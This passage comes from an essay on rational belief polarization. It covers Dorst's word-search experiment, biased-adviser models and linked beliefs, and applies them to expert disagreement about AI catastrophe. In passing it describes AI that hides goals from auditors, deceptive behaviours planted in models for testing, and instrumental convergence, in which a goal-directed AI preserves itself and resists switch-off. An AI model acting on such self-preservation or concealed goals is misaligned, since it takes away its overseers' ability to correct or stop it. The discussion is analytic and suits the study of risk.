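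If she finds a word, she knows what to think. If she doesn't, her evidence is ambiguous, because she can't tell whether her credence should be 1/3 or 2/3. She should still want to search, because searching lowers her expected squared error about the coin from 0.25 (if she stays at 1/2) to 0.17 in the standard model and 0.08 in Dorst's. In Dorst's model, her credence always moves towards the truth, but it drifts upwards overall because it moves further when there is a word (up 33 points on average) than when there isn't (down 17).

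Dorst proves that the expected credence also rises with other numbers. It rises in any model of this type that Haley values, as long as a failed search can be ambiguous and never justifies a credence lower than the one she would have if she learned only that she had failed.

### What the experiment found

Dorst tested the idea on 250 English speakers recruited online, and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. He randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Half of the participants did word searches. For the heads group, a string had a solution if a coin landed heads, and for the tails group, if it landed tails.

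The other half saw marbles drawn from urns. In their heads group, a black marble proved that the coin had landed heads, while any other colour was weak evidence for tails. The tails group had the reverse. The marbles tested whether people split simply because they underreact to weak evidence, since the correct response to a marble is never ambiguous. Everyone did four tasks, each about a new coin. The table gives their average final credence in heads.

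| | Word searches | Marbles |
|---|---|---|
| Heads group | 57.7% | 54.6% |
| Tails group | 36.3% | 48.1% |
| Gap in percentage points | 21.4 | 6.5 |

The gap between the groups was about 15 points wider with word searches than with marbles (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 23), and the interaction between group and type of task was significant (p < 0.001). Dorst had registered the prediction in advance, but not this test of it. He had planned only to compare the confidence intervals of the two gaps, which gave the same result. One of his six main predictions failed, because the heads group's average was not significantly higher with word searches than with marbles.

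The experiment shows that an experimenter can foresee which way people's opinions will shift. Dorst acknowledges that it doesn't show that the participants could foresee this themselves, because he didn't ask them.

It also leaves open why they drifted. People may underestimate how good they are at finding words. Someone who finds half of the words but expects to find only a quarter will lower her credence to 43 percent after a failed search, when 33 would be correct. Over many searches her credence will average 57 percent, very close to the heads group's figure. She obeys Reflection given her own estimate of her success rate, and only an observer who knows the true rate can predict the drift. The marbles can't rule this out, because participants knew what was in the urns but not how often they would miss a word.

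Individual participants also did not become noticeably more accurate, though the model implies that rational people should. Dorst reports that squared error fell from 0.25 to 0.17 in both groups, but he calculated this from each group's average answers, in which individual errors partly cancel out. Individual answers had standard deviations of about 30 points. With that scatter included, their average squared error was still about 0.25, the same as answering 50 percent every time. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that participants drifted because they were reasoning well. The theory concerns what rational people would do, though people who were only roughly rational might still drift in the predicted direction.

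### From a small drift to near certainty

An expected rise of eight points does not by itself explain how political camps become confident in opposing views. Dorst gets a stronger effect by having Haley repeat the search with many independent coins. Suppose she does 100 searches and exactly 50 coins land heads, and she finds 25 words and misses 25. She is then certain of heads for the 25 coins whose words she found, at 2/3 for the 25 whose words she missed and at 1/3 for the 50 that landed tails. She expects 25 + 16.7 + 16.7, or about 58 heads. If she treats the coins as independent, she is about 97 percent confident that more than half landed heads, up from 46 percent at the start. She is wrong, because exactly half did. Before the first search, she could have predicted that she would end up confident of this whether or not it was true.

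The full value of evidence rules this out. If Haley trusted her later credences on every question, and thought there was a 90 percent chance that she would end up at least 90 percent confident of a claim, she would already have to be at least 81 percent confident of it. Dorst also proves that if Haley values the first update, and will value the second after making the first, she must value the two together. So there must be at least one update that she doesn't value when she reaches it. If she simply repeats the search, this happens at the second one, because the ambiguity left by the first makes the next update too risky.

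Dorst avoids this problem by having Haley forget the letters after each search but keep her credence about the coin. While she remembers the letters, she can wonder whether her credence should be 1/3 or 2/3. Once she has forgotten them, she has nothing left to reassess, so it is rational to keep the credence she has, and she knows this. Her doubt disappears without changing her credence, and she starts the next search afresh.

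But a person who might forget anything cannot fully value the update, since a decision could depend on what she forgot. Dorst therefore weakens the standard, so that an update counts as rational if the person values it for decisions about the most detailed question she should care about. Haley has no reason to care about the letters, so for her that question is how each search went and how each coin landed.

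Under this weaker standard, each step can be rational while the series has a predictable and extreme result (Theorem 5.1). Haley knows in advance that each search will be worth doing when the time comes, and that forgetting the letters won't harm her view of the coins. Yet with enough searches, she can be arbitrarily confident at the start that she will end up arbitrarily confident that most coins landed heads. She would then choose to do the first search but not the whole series, although after each search she is willing to do the next.

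Her counterpart Thomas gets a solvable string when the coin lands tails, and his opinion shifts just as far in the opposite direction. Meeting him hardly changes her mind, because she had predicted his view. Whether they are justified in holding firm is a separate question. They could narrow the gap by telling each other which words they had found. But Dorst suggests that people in a real dispute can't remember or discuss all the small pieces of evidence that shaped their overall view.

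Haley has a simple way to check her estimate, though, because she remembers finding 25 words. If she gave each of the other 75 coins a credence of 1/3, as in the standard model, she would expect 25 + 25 = 50 heads, which is correct. This cruder method is less accurate about single coins, but its errors cancel out in the total, while her own method overestimates the number of heads. Dorst replies that by this stage she has no rational way to lower her confidence, because she can't tell which of her credences are too high and should expect to lose accuracy by lowering any one of them.

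That answer depends on the weakened standard. Dorst conjectures that predictable polarization would be impossible if the person also had to value each update for questions about which opinions are rational. He sees no need to require this of someone who only wants to know how the coins landed. But it seems reasonable to require it of experts, because part of their job is to ask whether the evidence justifies their confidence.

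### Would a complete prior remove the ambiguity?

The LessWrong post *Contra Kevin Dorst’s Rational Polarization* defends the standard view, arguing that a Bayesian should have a prior over every combination of what might be true and what she might observe. Haley would then have a credence for each combination of whether there is a word and whether she finds one. If she is also sensitive to subtle hints, the hints she notices count as observations too. Once the prior covers all of this, there is only one correct response to each observation, and Reflection follows.

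For example, suppose that whenever Haley fails to find a word, she has a hunch about whether there is one, and that hunch is right 80 percent of the time. Her credence that there is a word should be 2/3 after a hunch that there is one and 1/9 after a hunch that there isn't. She has the first kind of hunch in 30 percent of searches and the second in 45 percent, and she finds a word in the other 25 percent. Her expected credence is therefore 0.30 × 2/3 + 0.45 × 1/9 + 0.25 × 1 = 1/2, the same as before she searched.

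Dorst would say that this assumes Haley can always tell for certain which hunch she had. The abstract of a conference talk, *Polarization is not (standard) Bayesian* (2022), also traces the problem to this kind of assumption, rather than to the use of probabilities or the value of evidence. The assumption is that the possible pieces of evidence divide up neatly, so that a person always knows which one she has received.

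Even if Haley can't identify her hunches, she can see the credence she writes down. In Dorst's model, if she always responded rationally, she would write 2/3 only when she had missed a word. If she were also sure of her own rationality, she could infer from her credence whether there was a word. The evidence stays ambiguous because she isn't sure she has responded rationally. With enough feedback on past searches, she could learn how well her written credences track the truth, and her doubt would fade. Dorst's account is therefore most plausible where people get little feedback on their judgements.

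Both sides accept that real people violate Reflection, and they disagree mainly about whether to call this irrational. The LessWrong post concedes that nobody can maintain credences over every possible observation, and that the shortcuts people take may well produce predictable drift, but it counts that drift as a failure of rationality. Dorst notes in a forum comment that philosophers commonly define rationality as doing the best one can to reach the truth, and that limits on people's mental resources look like limits on what they can do. He grants that this is controversial.

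### Can Haley respond to a signal she can't identify?

The same post has a more specific complaint about word-likeness. In Dorst's model, a string is word-like exactly when there is a word, so according to the post, word-likeness is indistinguishable from the existence of a word and useless as something for Haley to observe.

Dorst replies that people can respond to something without knowing that they are, just as a person can be humble without knowing it. When Haley misses a word, she can be only 2/3 confident that the string was word-like, only 2/3 confident that 2/3 is the right level of confidence, and so on. The mathematics is consistent, but it doesn't show that people have this kind of sensitivity.

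Dorst's experiment included a preregistered test of it. Among participants who reported finding no word, those with solvable strings should have been more confident that a word existed than those with unsolvable ones. Their average confidence was 42 and 39 percent, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.13). Dorst noticed that many people who reported finding a word were not very confident that one existed, and suspected that these reports were unreliable. He then counted people as having found a word only if they were 100 percent confident. The averages for everyone else were 52 and 45 percent, and the difference became significant (p = 0.003).

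He acknowledges that he had not registered this change. It also wrongly counts someone who found the word but answered 95 percent as having missed it. Such people raise the average for solvable strings even if nobody can sense a word they haven't found. The evidence for the model's central mechanism is therefore weak.

Dorst's later paper *Ideological Bayesians* describes another route to predictable polarization. In its model, people have limited attention and update only on the answer to the question they ask about what they see. When a speaker makes a remark that is both insightful and aggressive, admirers are more likely to notice the insight and critics the aggression. The model drops the requirement that people update on everything they observe.

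### Selling a future credence

A reader commenting on the LessWrong post tried to turn Haley's drift into a sure loss. With the figures from the word search, the reader would pay her 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. He would also pay her 42 cents now for a ticket, to be delivered after the search, that pays $1 if it landed tails. She expects to value a tails ticket at 42 cents by then, because her credence in heads will average 58 percent. The two tickets would cost him 92 cents and together pay $1 however the coin landed.

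Haley can refuse the second trade. A tails ticket is worth 50 cents to her now, because she thinks it has an even chance of paying out. In another comment, someone asks why she would turn down 49 cents for a ticket she expects to value less a few seconds later. She would turn it down because she cares what the ticket will pay, and her later valuation doesn't change the payout.

A more elaborate scheme does work, provided Haley expects the credence she writes down to match the rational one on average. Before the search, a bookmaker buys a heads ticket from her for 50 cents. He also sells her, for 58 cents, a promise to pay her one cent for each percentage point of credence in heads that she writes down after the search. He then sells the ticket back to her at one cent per point, so the promise pays her exactly the price of the ticket. She has her ticket back, but she received 50 cents for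 it and paid 58 for the promise, so she loses 8 cents however the coin landed, although each trade seemed fair to her when she made it.

Dorst's proof that valuable updates are safe from Dutch books doesn't cover this scheme, because it applies to bets whose terms are fixed in advance, and here the price of the ticket depends on Haley's credence. The bookmaker exploits the difference between her present credence and the one she expects to have. Someone who thinks rational credences must fit together over time will take the loss as proof that she is irrational. But the loss is acceptable if all that matters is whether the search helps her make decisions about the coin, because for any fixed bet on the coin she still does at least as well, on average, by searching first.

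### Where evidence about AI might be ambiguous

Dorst's theory is about reasoning in general, and his experiment used puzzles and marbles. Applying it to the split over AI catastrophe is speculation, and no one appears to have tested it on AI experts.

Looking for a flaw in a long argument is the closest parallel to a word search. Dorst told MIT News, in *How do reasonable people disagree*, that finding a flaw in a study gives clear evidence against it, while finding none can leave a reader unsure what to think. Arguments about AI catastrophe often have many steps and rely on loosely defined terms such as "goal" or "control". A reader who spots a bad inference knows to count it against the argument, but one who finds none may still feel that something is wrong, without being able to tell whether that feeling reflects good judgement or reluctance to accept the conclusion.

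If this works as Haley's search does, the direction of drift depends on what people look for. Suppose a reader is 25 percent confident that AI will cause a catastrophe, and she checks an argument that it will. She thinks there is an even chance that the argument has a serious flaw. Her confidence in catastrophe would be 20 percent if she knew it had one and 30 percent if she knew it didn't. Dorst uses the same figures for a study on guns. Her expected credence that there is a flaw rises from 50 to 58 percent, so her expected credence in catastrophe falls from 25 to 24.2 percent. Someone who checked an equally strong argument for safety would expect their credence in catastrophe to rise by the same amount.

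A shift of 0.8 points is tiny, so this process could create opposing camps only if people repeated it many times with largely separate arguments. Much of the debate consists of variations on a few arguments, and checking the same argument again would add much less to the shift.

Tests of AI systems could have the same structure. An auditor who searches a model for hidden goals may find a clear one, or may find nothing and be unsure how much that should reassure her. On Dorst's account, she could expect to become more suspicious on average, while a colleague who looked for mistakes in reports of hidden goals could expect to become less suspicious. A new researcher choosing between these two jobs might then, like Cohen, be able to guess before seeing any evidence how her views would change.

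Other evidence about AI is probably not ambiguous in this sense. A model's score on a well-understood test may be weak evidence about catastrophe, but people can often agree on how weak it is. A failed search also becomes less ambiguous once people know how often they miss what they are looking for. Researchers could measure this by planting errors in long arguments, much as they could plant deceptive behaviours in AI models. A reader who knew that she missed 40 percent of serious flaws could treat a fruitless search as weak evidence with a definite strength, like a red marble. But critics of an argument may not agree on what would count as a real flaw in it.

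## Choosing which evidence to gather

Nobody has time to read everything written about AI risk, and people often choose authors who already agree with them. Even a reader who only wants to make good decisions can have reason to choose this way, though it looks like bias. When two readers who disagree both do this, their disagreement can grow.

### Why a like-minded adviser can be more useful

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert modeled how a rational person should use imperfect advice. He found that under some reasonable conditions she should seek out advice biased toward her own view, even if it is no easier to get than other advice and she doesn't enjoy it more. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's model to foreign policy and gave an intuitive reason for this result. A biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation warns a leader of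 danger in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

Suppose two officials must each decide whether to delay the release of an AI model. A delay means a loss of 3 units but prevents a loss of 10 if the model is dangerous, so an official should order one if her credence in danger exceeds 30 percent. The doubtful official starts at 10 percent and the worried official at 70. Each has time to consult only one of two analysts, S and W. S rarely raises the alarm. He says "danger" with probability 0.5 if the model is dangerous and 0.02 if it isn't. W raises the alarm readily, with probability 0.98 if the model is dangerous and 0.5 if it isn't. Both officials know these figures.

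| Official and analyst | Chance of hearing "danger" | Credence after "danger" | Credence after "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful (10%), S | 7% | 74% | 5% |
| Doubtful (10%), W | 55% | 18% | 0.4% |
| Worried (70%), S | 36% | 98% | 54% |
| Worried (70%), W | 84% | 82% | 9% |

Only S can move the doubtful official across the 30 percent line, because W raises so many false alarms that an alarm from W is weak evidence. The worried official can cross it only after hearing from W, since S misses half of all dangerous models and his reassurance is weak. On average, consulting S saves the doubtful official 0.30 units and consulting W saves the worried official 0.35, while consulting the other analyst would save each of them nothing.

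Following W instead of S means ordering a delay in an extra 48 percent of cases, whether or not the model is dangerous. Those extra delays are worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 30 percent, so W is the better choice above that point and S below it. The doubtful and worried officials would each choose the same analyst if they had no decision to make and only wanted an accurate credence. The doubtful official's expected squared error would fall from 0.09 to 0.06 with S but only to 0.08 with W. The worried official's would fall from 0.21 to 0.14 with W but only to 0.17 with S.

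Each official will probably hear what she already thought. S says "safe" 93 percent of the time, which takes the doubtful official from 10 to 5 percent, and W says "danger" 84 percent of the time, which takes the worried official from 70 to 82. But Reflection still holds for both:

Doubtful official, S: 0.068 × 0.735 + 0.932 × 0.054 = 0.10

Worried official, W: 0.836 × 0.821 + 0.164 × 0.085 = 0.70

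### Verdicts without the evidence

People prefer like-minded advisers partly because advice leaves out detail. Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, studies advisers who give a simple recommendation instead of the detailed information behind it. Someone who leans strongly towards one action needs strong evidence to change course, so an adviser who recommends the alternative on weak evidence is of little use to her. She prefers an adviser who shares her leaning, and the advice she gets then tends to reinforce it.

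To see how this divides people, suppose analysts S and W look at the same test of the model and differ only in how much evidence each needs before saying "danger".

| Test result | Chance if dangerous | Chance if not | S says | W says | Doubtful official after S | Worried official after W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 50% | 2% | danger | danger | 74% | 82% |
| Unclear | 48% | 48% | safe | danger | 5% | 82% |
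| Reassuring | 2% | 50% | safe | safe | 5% | 9% |

An unclear result has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should change nobody's mind. But each official knows only her analyst's verdict, so the doubtful official drops from 10 to 5 percent and the worried official rises from 70 to 82 percent, without either making a mistake. If they told each other what they had heard, they could work out that the test was unclear and return to their original estimates. The analysts could also prevent the officials from moving further apart by publishing the result itself.

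When the test is unclear, which happens in 48 percent of cases, the gap between the officials grows from 60 to 77 percentage points. Otherwise it shrinks to 9 points or fewer. The average gap falls to about 40 points, whether or not the model is dangerous. In this example, reading like-minded sources often increases disagreement but reduces it on average.

Suen adds that the bias can become permanent if information is costly. Suppose the doubtful official can pay for further independent tests, with S reporting on each. After three "safe" verdicts in a row, she puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 1.5 percent, and even a "danger" verdict would raise it only to 27 percent. If she looks just one report ahead, she has no reason to pay for another. But S would give three "safe" verdicts in a row about a dangerous model one time in eight. The worried official could likewise stop at 95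 percent after three "danger" verdicts from W, who would give them about a harmless model one time in eight.

People who agree on the probabilities can also choose different sources because they disagree about how much harm a delay would do. Suppose two officials both start at 10 percent. One thinks a delay would do so little harm that she would order it at anything above 5 percent, while the other would order it only above 30 percent. She should consult W, and he should consult S. If each gets an unclear result, her estimate rises to 18 percent and his falls to 5. Experts on AI disagree about how much harm a slowdown would do, so some of the difference in their estimates of danger could have started as a disagreement about that harm.

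*The Status Quo and Belief Polarization of Inattentive Agents* (Novák, Matveenko and Ravaioli, 2024) uses a related model to show that people with identical beliefs can move apart, even on average given what is actually true, if they value the status quo differently. For example, two managers think a new system is equally likely to fail 1, 2 or 3 percent of the time. One manager's current system fails 1.5 percent of the time and the other's fails 2.5 percent. Each checks only whether the new system beats her own. If its true failure rate is 2 percent, the first learns that it is worse than hers and raises her average estimate to 2.5 percent, while the second learns that it is better and lowers hers to 1.5 percent. Anyone who knew the true rate could have predicted both shifts, but neither manager could have predicted her own. A laboratory experiment in the paper confirmed both the way people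 acquire information in the model and the systematic polarization that follows.

### Reading only part of the evidence

People who receive the same document may still read different amounts of it. Vaccari (2024), in *Belief patterns with information processing*, models evidence in two parts, only the second of which takes time and effort to read. In his example, two people bet on whether A or B is true, and a correct guess pays 1. The first part points to the truth 60 percent of the time. The second does so 80 percent of the time, but reading it takes time and effort worth 0.1.

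The first person starts 70 percent confident in A and the second starts at 30 percent. Suppose the free part favours A. The first person rises to 78 percent and the second to 39, so both move towards A and end up slightly closer together. Reading on would raise the first person's chance of a correct guess only from 78 to 80 percent, which isn't worth the cost, so he stops. It would raise the second person's chance from 61 to 80 percent, so she pays to read on. If the costly part favours B, her confidence in A falls to 14 percent while his stays at 78, and the two have polarized. He would have fallen to 47 percent if he had read the costly part too.

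Only the person whose expectations the free part contradicted reads on. An observer who assumed that both had read everything might accuse the person who stopped of confirmation bias, and the person who read on of scrutinising only unwelcome evidence. Vaccari proves that two people can polarize in this model only if one reads just the free part, the other reads both parts, and the two parts conflict. The costly part must also be the more informative one. Even when people's priors and the reading cost allow polarization, it happens at most half the time.

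A laboratory's safety report with a short summary and a long technical appendix has roughly this structure. The model implies that worried readers are more likely to open the appendix if the summary is reassuring, and sceptics are more likely to open it if the summary is alarming. People whose views are too extreme for the appendix to change would ignore it, however little effort it took to read.

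*Inattention and belief polarization* (Nimark and Sundaresan, 2019) models people who choose what kind of signal to receive. They choose signals that are more likely to reinforce what they already believe (the confirmation effect). As they become surer, they also choose less informative signals, until they choose signals that carry no information (the complacency effect). These effects build on each other over time, so people who start out identical can end up in two groups at opposite extremes.

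The complacency effect depends on what determines the effort of paying attention. It always holds if the effort rises with channel capacity, the most information a signal could carry to anyone. It can fail if the effort rises with the reduction in entropy, the uncertainty that the signal is expected to remove for this particular person. Someone who is nearly certain has little uncertainty left to remove, so under the second assumption even a detailed signal takes her little effort. A researcher who has to read a whole paper, however sure she already is about its subject, seems closer to the first case.

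In *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention*, Yeon-Koo Che and Konrad Mierendorff (2019) model a person who divides her attention between two slanted news sources until she is ready to decide. In their model, people with extreme beliefs choose the source that leans their way, but people with moderate beliefs choose the one that leans against them. Rational people at opposite extremes should therefore stay divided, while moderates should move towards views they don't yet hold.

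### How people choose in the laboratory

Whether a like-minded source is best depends on how it is slanted. *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources* (Charness, Oprea and Yuksel, 2018) tested whether people notice this. The 344 participants chose one of two computerised advisers, then guessed the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of 20 green and orange balls. They knew how many balls of each colour the urn held and how often each adviser erred.

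Some advisers were biased by commission, meaning that they sometimes gave false reports. The green-biased adviser always reported a green ball correctly but called 30 percent of orange balls green, and the orange-biased adviser did the reverse. If 80 percent of the balls are green, a participant who follows the green-biased adviser guesses correctly 94 percent of the time. With the orange-biased adviser, a participant can do no better than always guess green, which is right 80 percent of the time. People should therefore choose the adviser biased toward the color they already think more likely, as they should with S and W.

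Other advisers were biased by omission. They never gave a false report but sometimes gave none. The green-biased adviser revealed 70 percent of green balls and 30 percent of orange ones, and the orange-biased adviser did the reverse. With the same urn, participants can now reach 94 percent accuracy with the orange-biased adviser but only 86 percent with the green-biased one, because someone who already expects green mainly needs to be told when a ball is orange.

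Participants chose the better adviser 64 percent of the time when the bias was by commission and 52 percent when it was by omission. In control problems where one adviser was plainly better, they chose correctly 89 percent of the time, so they seem to have understood the task. Charness and colleagues could match 70 percent of participants to a consistent rule, allowing two errors in twelve choices. Of these, 35 percent chose optimally, 35 percent chose the adviser biased toward what they already believed, 17 percent chose the one biased against it, and the rest chose the adviser most likely to reveal the answer with certainty.

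The participants had no reason to want the ball to be green and no doubts about how reliable the advisers were, so neither motive nor distrust explains why people chose the like-minded adviser. Many gave thoughtful but mistaken arguments for their rule. People who always chose the like-minded adviser achieved less than half of the possible improvement in their guesses, compared with 91 percent for those who chose optimally. They also made poorer use of the reports they received. So the rational models describe some people well, but others read like-minded sources out of a habit that is right only in some situations.

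The best choice of what to read about AI depends partly on whether a source leaves out true findings or raises false alarms. Suppose a sceptic must choose between two newsletters, one worried about AI catastrophe and one sceptical of it. Both report only true findings, but each tends to leave out those that don't suit its editors. She should subscribe to the worried one, since it is more likely to print a finding that would change her mind. A preference for like-minded sources is easier to defend when the alternative is a commentator who often raises false alarms.

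### Checking the arguments one is good at refuting

Dorst extends the case for selective attention to choosing which arguments to scrutinise. He suggests that as people become convinced of a view, they learn to rebut objections and so get better at finding flaws in arguments against it. If so, scrutinising those arguments is often the best use of their time.

The advantage of checking the unwelcome argument can be large. Suppose a reader thinks each of two arguments has an even chance of containing a flaw. If a flaw exists, she has an 80 percent chance of finding it in the unwelcome argument and a 20 percent chance in the welcome one. If she updates by Bayes' rule, checking the unwelcome argument lowers her expected squared error about whether it is flawed from 0.25 to 0.08, while checking the welcome one lowers it only to 0.22.

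This makes selective scrutiny reasonable, but under Reflection it doesn't yet make her drift. Dorst gets drift by making failed searches ambiguous, as in Haley's word search. He randomly generated many such searches and found that the more likely a person was to find an existing flaw, the more she could expect the search to improve her accuracy. He then simulated two groups who began 50 percent confident in a claim. At each step, they saw two studies and scrutinised the one where they expected scrutiny to improve their accuracy more. One group was better at finding flaws in studies against the claim, and the other in studies for it. Over hundreds of searches, the first group became more confident in the claim and the second less.

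Dorst grants that someone choosing a policy for her whole life would expect to be more accurate if she scrutinised both sides evenly. Selective scrutiny is best only when she decides one study at a time, so a reader who knows about this problem has good reason to commit to a rule of even scrutiny. Dorst also cites experiments in which people told to be unbiased still favoured their own side, while people made to scrutinise both sides equally did not. His model predicts this pattern, but so would a theory that people forget to check arguments they like.

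The simulation also assumes the difference in skill instead of explaining how it arose. Dorst attributes it to social groups, which expose people to different arguments. He supposes that people recognise good arguments as good more easily than they recognise bad ones as bad. In one of his examples, a person who is 50 percent confident in a claim should expect to be 53 percent confident, on average, after hearing an argument for it. Two groups who hear arguments from opposite sides would then come to disagree more. Careful checking can weaken or reverse this effect.

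The same idea might explain why people seek out arguments for their own side in some experiments and not in others. Dorst notes that they do so more when they expect the arguments to be good. On his account, people are unlikely to find flaws in a polished argument, so they prefer to read the one they expect to find convincing. When the arguments are weak, they can learn more from one they know how to refute. He calls this model speculative.

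### Correcting for slant

A rational reader should allow for the slant of her sources. The two officials did, which is why S's report of "safe" lowered the doubtful official's credence only from 10 to 5 percent. If each official had instead assumed that her analyst was equally accurate on dangerous and harmless models, at 74 percent, the average of his actual accuracy on the two, her credence would tend to shift in a predictable direction. Calculated from their own starting credences, the doubtful official's credence after one report would average 5 percent instead of 10, and the worried official's would average 80 percent instead of 70. Anyone who knew about the slant could foresee the direction of both shifts. Much of what people fear about echo chambers may come from this error and not from the choice of source.

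People can avoid the error when the slant is obvious. Calford and Chakraborty (2022), in *The Value of and Demand for Diverse News Sources*, gave participants signals with a transparent bias, and 63 percent made unbiased reports. The others corrected either too little or too much. But outside a laboratory nobody publishes a commentator's error rates, and a reader who follows only one side has few chances to learn them.

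Selective reading may also be too rare to explain much. Danenberg cites Gentzkow and Shapiro, who found that selective exposure online is limited, and experiments by Nyhan and colleagues that found no link between online echo chambers and polarization. Reading both sides can also be rational. Lorenzo and Richter (2024) show that the best choice of news depends on what a person expects to hear anyway, such as from friends, and that this could explain why people often follow like-minded media and also engage with opposing outlets.

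### What AI researchers read

Findings about the general public may not apply to AI experts, who choose from a specialist literature and often read for work. No one appears to have published a record of what concerned and sceptical experts read. Field asked experts how familiar they were with AI safety concepts, but someone can know a term without having read the case for it, or reject an argument after reading it closely.

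Judging by the models, the two camps may differ in how much they read about catastrophe as well as in which authors they choose. If a researcher puts the risk at one in a million, a report with a likelihood ratio of 25 would raise her estimate to 25 in a million, which would probably change nothing she does. She could reasonably skip that report and the next one too, even if the reports together would have changed her mind. Someone who is 99 percent sure of catastrophe has a similar reason to skip a reassuring report of the same strength, which would lower her estimate to about 80 percent.

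Researchers could learn more by recording experts' credences and what it would take to change their plans, then offering them a choice between summaries from each side. If experts choose for the reasons Calvert and Suen give, they should prefer the like-minded summary when the other side's writers often raise false alarms or give false reassurance, and the opposing summary when both are accurate but incomplete. Experts who chose the like-minded summary in both cases would resemble the participants who always picked the adviser that leaned their way.

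## Linked beliefs and the formation of worldviews

An estimate of the risk from AI usually depends on several questions, such as how soon powerful AI will arrive, whether it will have goals of its own and whether people could switch it off. Modest differences on each question can multiply into a large difference in the final estimate. But these differences produce camps only if people who give a worrying answer to one question also tend to give worrying answers to the others.

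### Six steps to a catastrophe

Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and people give each step a probability of either 0.8 or 0.3, assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Someone who gives 0.8 every time arrives at 0.8⁶, or 26 percent, for the catastrophe. Someone who gives three of each arrives at 1.4 percent, and someone who gives 0.3 every time arrives at 0.07 percent. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 360, although people differ by at most a factor of 2.7 on any single step.

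The table shows how a population would divide if half of its members gave 0.8 on each step. In the third column, each person's answers on different steps are unrelated. In the last column, half the people lean towards 0.8 and half towards 0.3, and 90 percent of the time each person gives the answer they lean towards.

| Steps given 0.8 | Chance of catastrophe | Share of people, answers unrelated | Share of people, answers linked |
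|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07% | 2% | 27% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 9% | 18% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 23% | 5% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 31% | 1% |
| 4 | 3.7% | 23% | 5% |
| 5 | 9.8% | 9% | 18% |
| 6 | 26% | 2% | 27% |

When the answers are unrelated, only one person in 64 reaches each extreme, and the middle is the most common position. Linking the answers nearly empties the middle and produces two clusters. A survey that reported each step separately would show the same even split in both populations.

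Links between the steps also affect what one person should conclude. Suppose someone thinks the steps are either all fairly likely, at 0.8, or all fairly unlikely, at 0.3, and considers the two possibilities equally likely. Their credence in catastrophe should be the average of 26 and 0.07 percent, which is about 13 percent. If they instead gave every step its average probability of 0.55 and multiplied, they would get 2.8 percent. That is too low, because each step that happens is evidence that the remaining steps are likely too.

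### Evidence that two questions share an answer

People could come to link two questions by learning how the answers are related. Danenberg shows that learning this can itself move two Bayesians' credences further apart. His smallest example concerns economic and immigration policy, but the same numbers work for the questions of whether advanced AI systems will have goals of their own and whether people will be unable to switch them off. A sceptic and a worried person start with the credences from that example. They then learn that the two questions have the same answer, from evidence that is equally likely whether that answer is yes or no.

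| Answers | Sceptic before | Sceptic after | Worried person before | Worried person after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No to both | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Yes to goals only | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Yes to switch-off failure only | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Yes to both | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

The evidence rules out the two mixed combinations, which held half of each person's credence, so their credence in each of the other two doubles. The sceptic's credence in "no" rises from 5/8 to 3/4 on each question, while the worried person's falls from 3/8 to 1/4. They have polarized on both questions at once, which might have seemed impossible given the results for a single scale. More evidence of the same kind won't narrow their disagreement, because it is equally likely under "yes to both" and "no to both".

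Danenberg proves that when there are two questions with two answers each, only this kind of evidence can permanently polarize people on both. The evidence must leave both answers to each question open, favour neither "yes" nor "no" overall, and link yes with yes and no with no. If the sceptic and the worried person had instead learned that exactly one of the answers was yes, both would have ended at 50 percent on each question.

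An argument that links the questions in only one direction isn't enough either. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives instrumental convergence as one reason to expect alignment to be hard. This is the thesis that an AI with almost any open-ended goal will also try to preserve itself and acquire resources, because these help it reach the goal. If the thesis is true, an AI that has goals is less likely to be easy to switch off. But an AI without goals could still be hard to switch off for some other reason, such as an economy that depends on it.

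If the two people use the thesis to rule out only the first of these combinations, their credences in each claim move in the same direction. The sceptic's credence that AI will have goals falls from 38 to 17 percent, and the worried person's falls from 63 to 50 percent. The sceptic's credence that people will be unable to switch it off rises from 38 to 50 percent, and the worried person's rises from 63 to 83 percent. To polarize, they would also have to accept the converse, that an AI without goals of its own would be easy to switch off.

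The effect is smaller for people who already expect the answers to match. In Danenberg's symmetrical version of the example, both people assign a total probability of δ to the mixed combinations. Each therefore sees a 1 − δ chance of learning that the answers match, which would widen the gap between them by δ/2 on each question. With δ at 50 percent, as in the table, the gap grows by 25 percentage points. With δ at 10 percent, they are very likely to learn that the answers match, but the gap grows by only 5 points. The same evidence would therefore do little to widen the gap between experts who have long thought of the questions as a package.

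### What the link does to the estimate of catastrophe

Now suppose catastrophe requires a yes to both questions. When the sceptic learns that the answers match, his credence in catastrophe rises from 1/8 to 1/4, and the worried person's rises from 3/8 to 3/4. The gap between them doubles, but they have not polarized about catastrophe, because both have become more worried.

Danenberg proves that this is unavoidable in the long run. If people agree on the likelihoods, unlimited evidence excludes some combinations of answers and leaves the rest indistinguishable. Everyone's credence falls to zero in each excluded combination and rises in each surviving one. If catastrophe happens only when every step happens, it is a single combination, so everyone must come to consider it either more probable or impossible. Unlimited evidence about how the steps fit together can therefore make sceptics surer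 of their answer on every separate step, but it cannot leave them less worried overall unless it rules catastrophe out.

If a yes to either question would be enough for a catastrophe, both people instead become less worried when they learn that the answers match. The sceptic's credence in catastrophe falls from 5/8 to 1/4, and the worried person's falls from 7/8 to 3/4.

The restriction disappears if catastrophe needs most of the steps but not all. Suppose there are three yes-or-no questions, and any two yeses are enough for a catastrophe. Both people give 1/8 to each of the six mixed combinations of answers. The sceptic gives 3/16 to three noes and 1/16 to three yeses, and the worried person swaps those two probabilities. If they learn that all three answers are the same, the sceptic's credence in catastrophe falls from 44 to 25 percent, and the worried person's rises from 56 to 75 percent.

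It also disappears if the evidence depends on a background question that is not one of the steps. One such question is K in the patched-deception example, the claim that tests miss many problems like the ones they find. If unlimited evidence showed only that catastrophe was coming if and only if K was true, people who put the probability of K above 50 percent would become more worried, and those who put it below 50 percent would become less worried.

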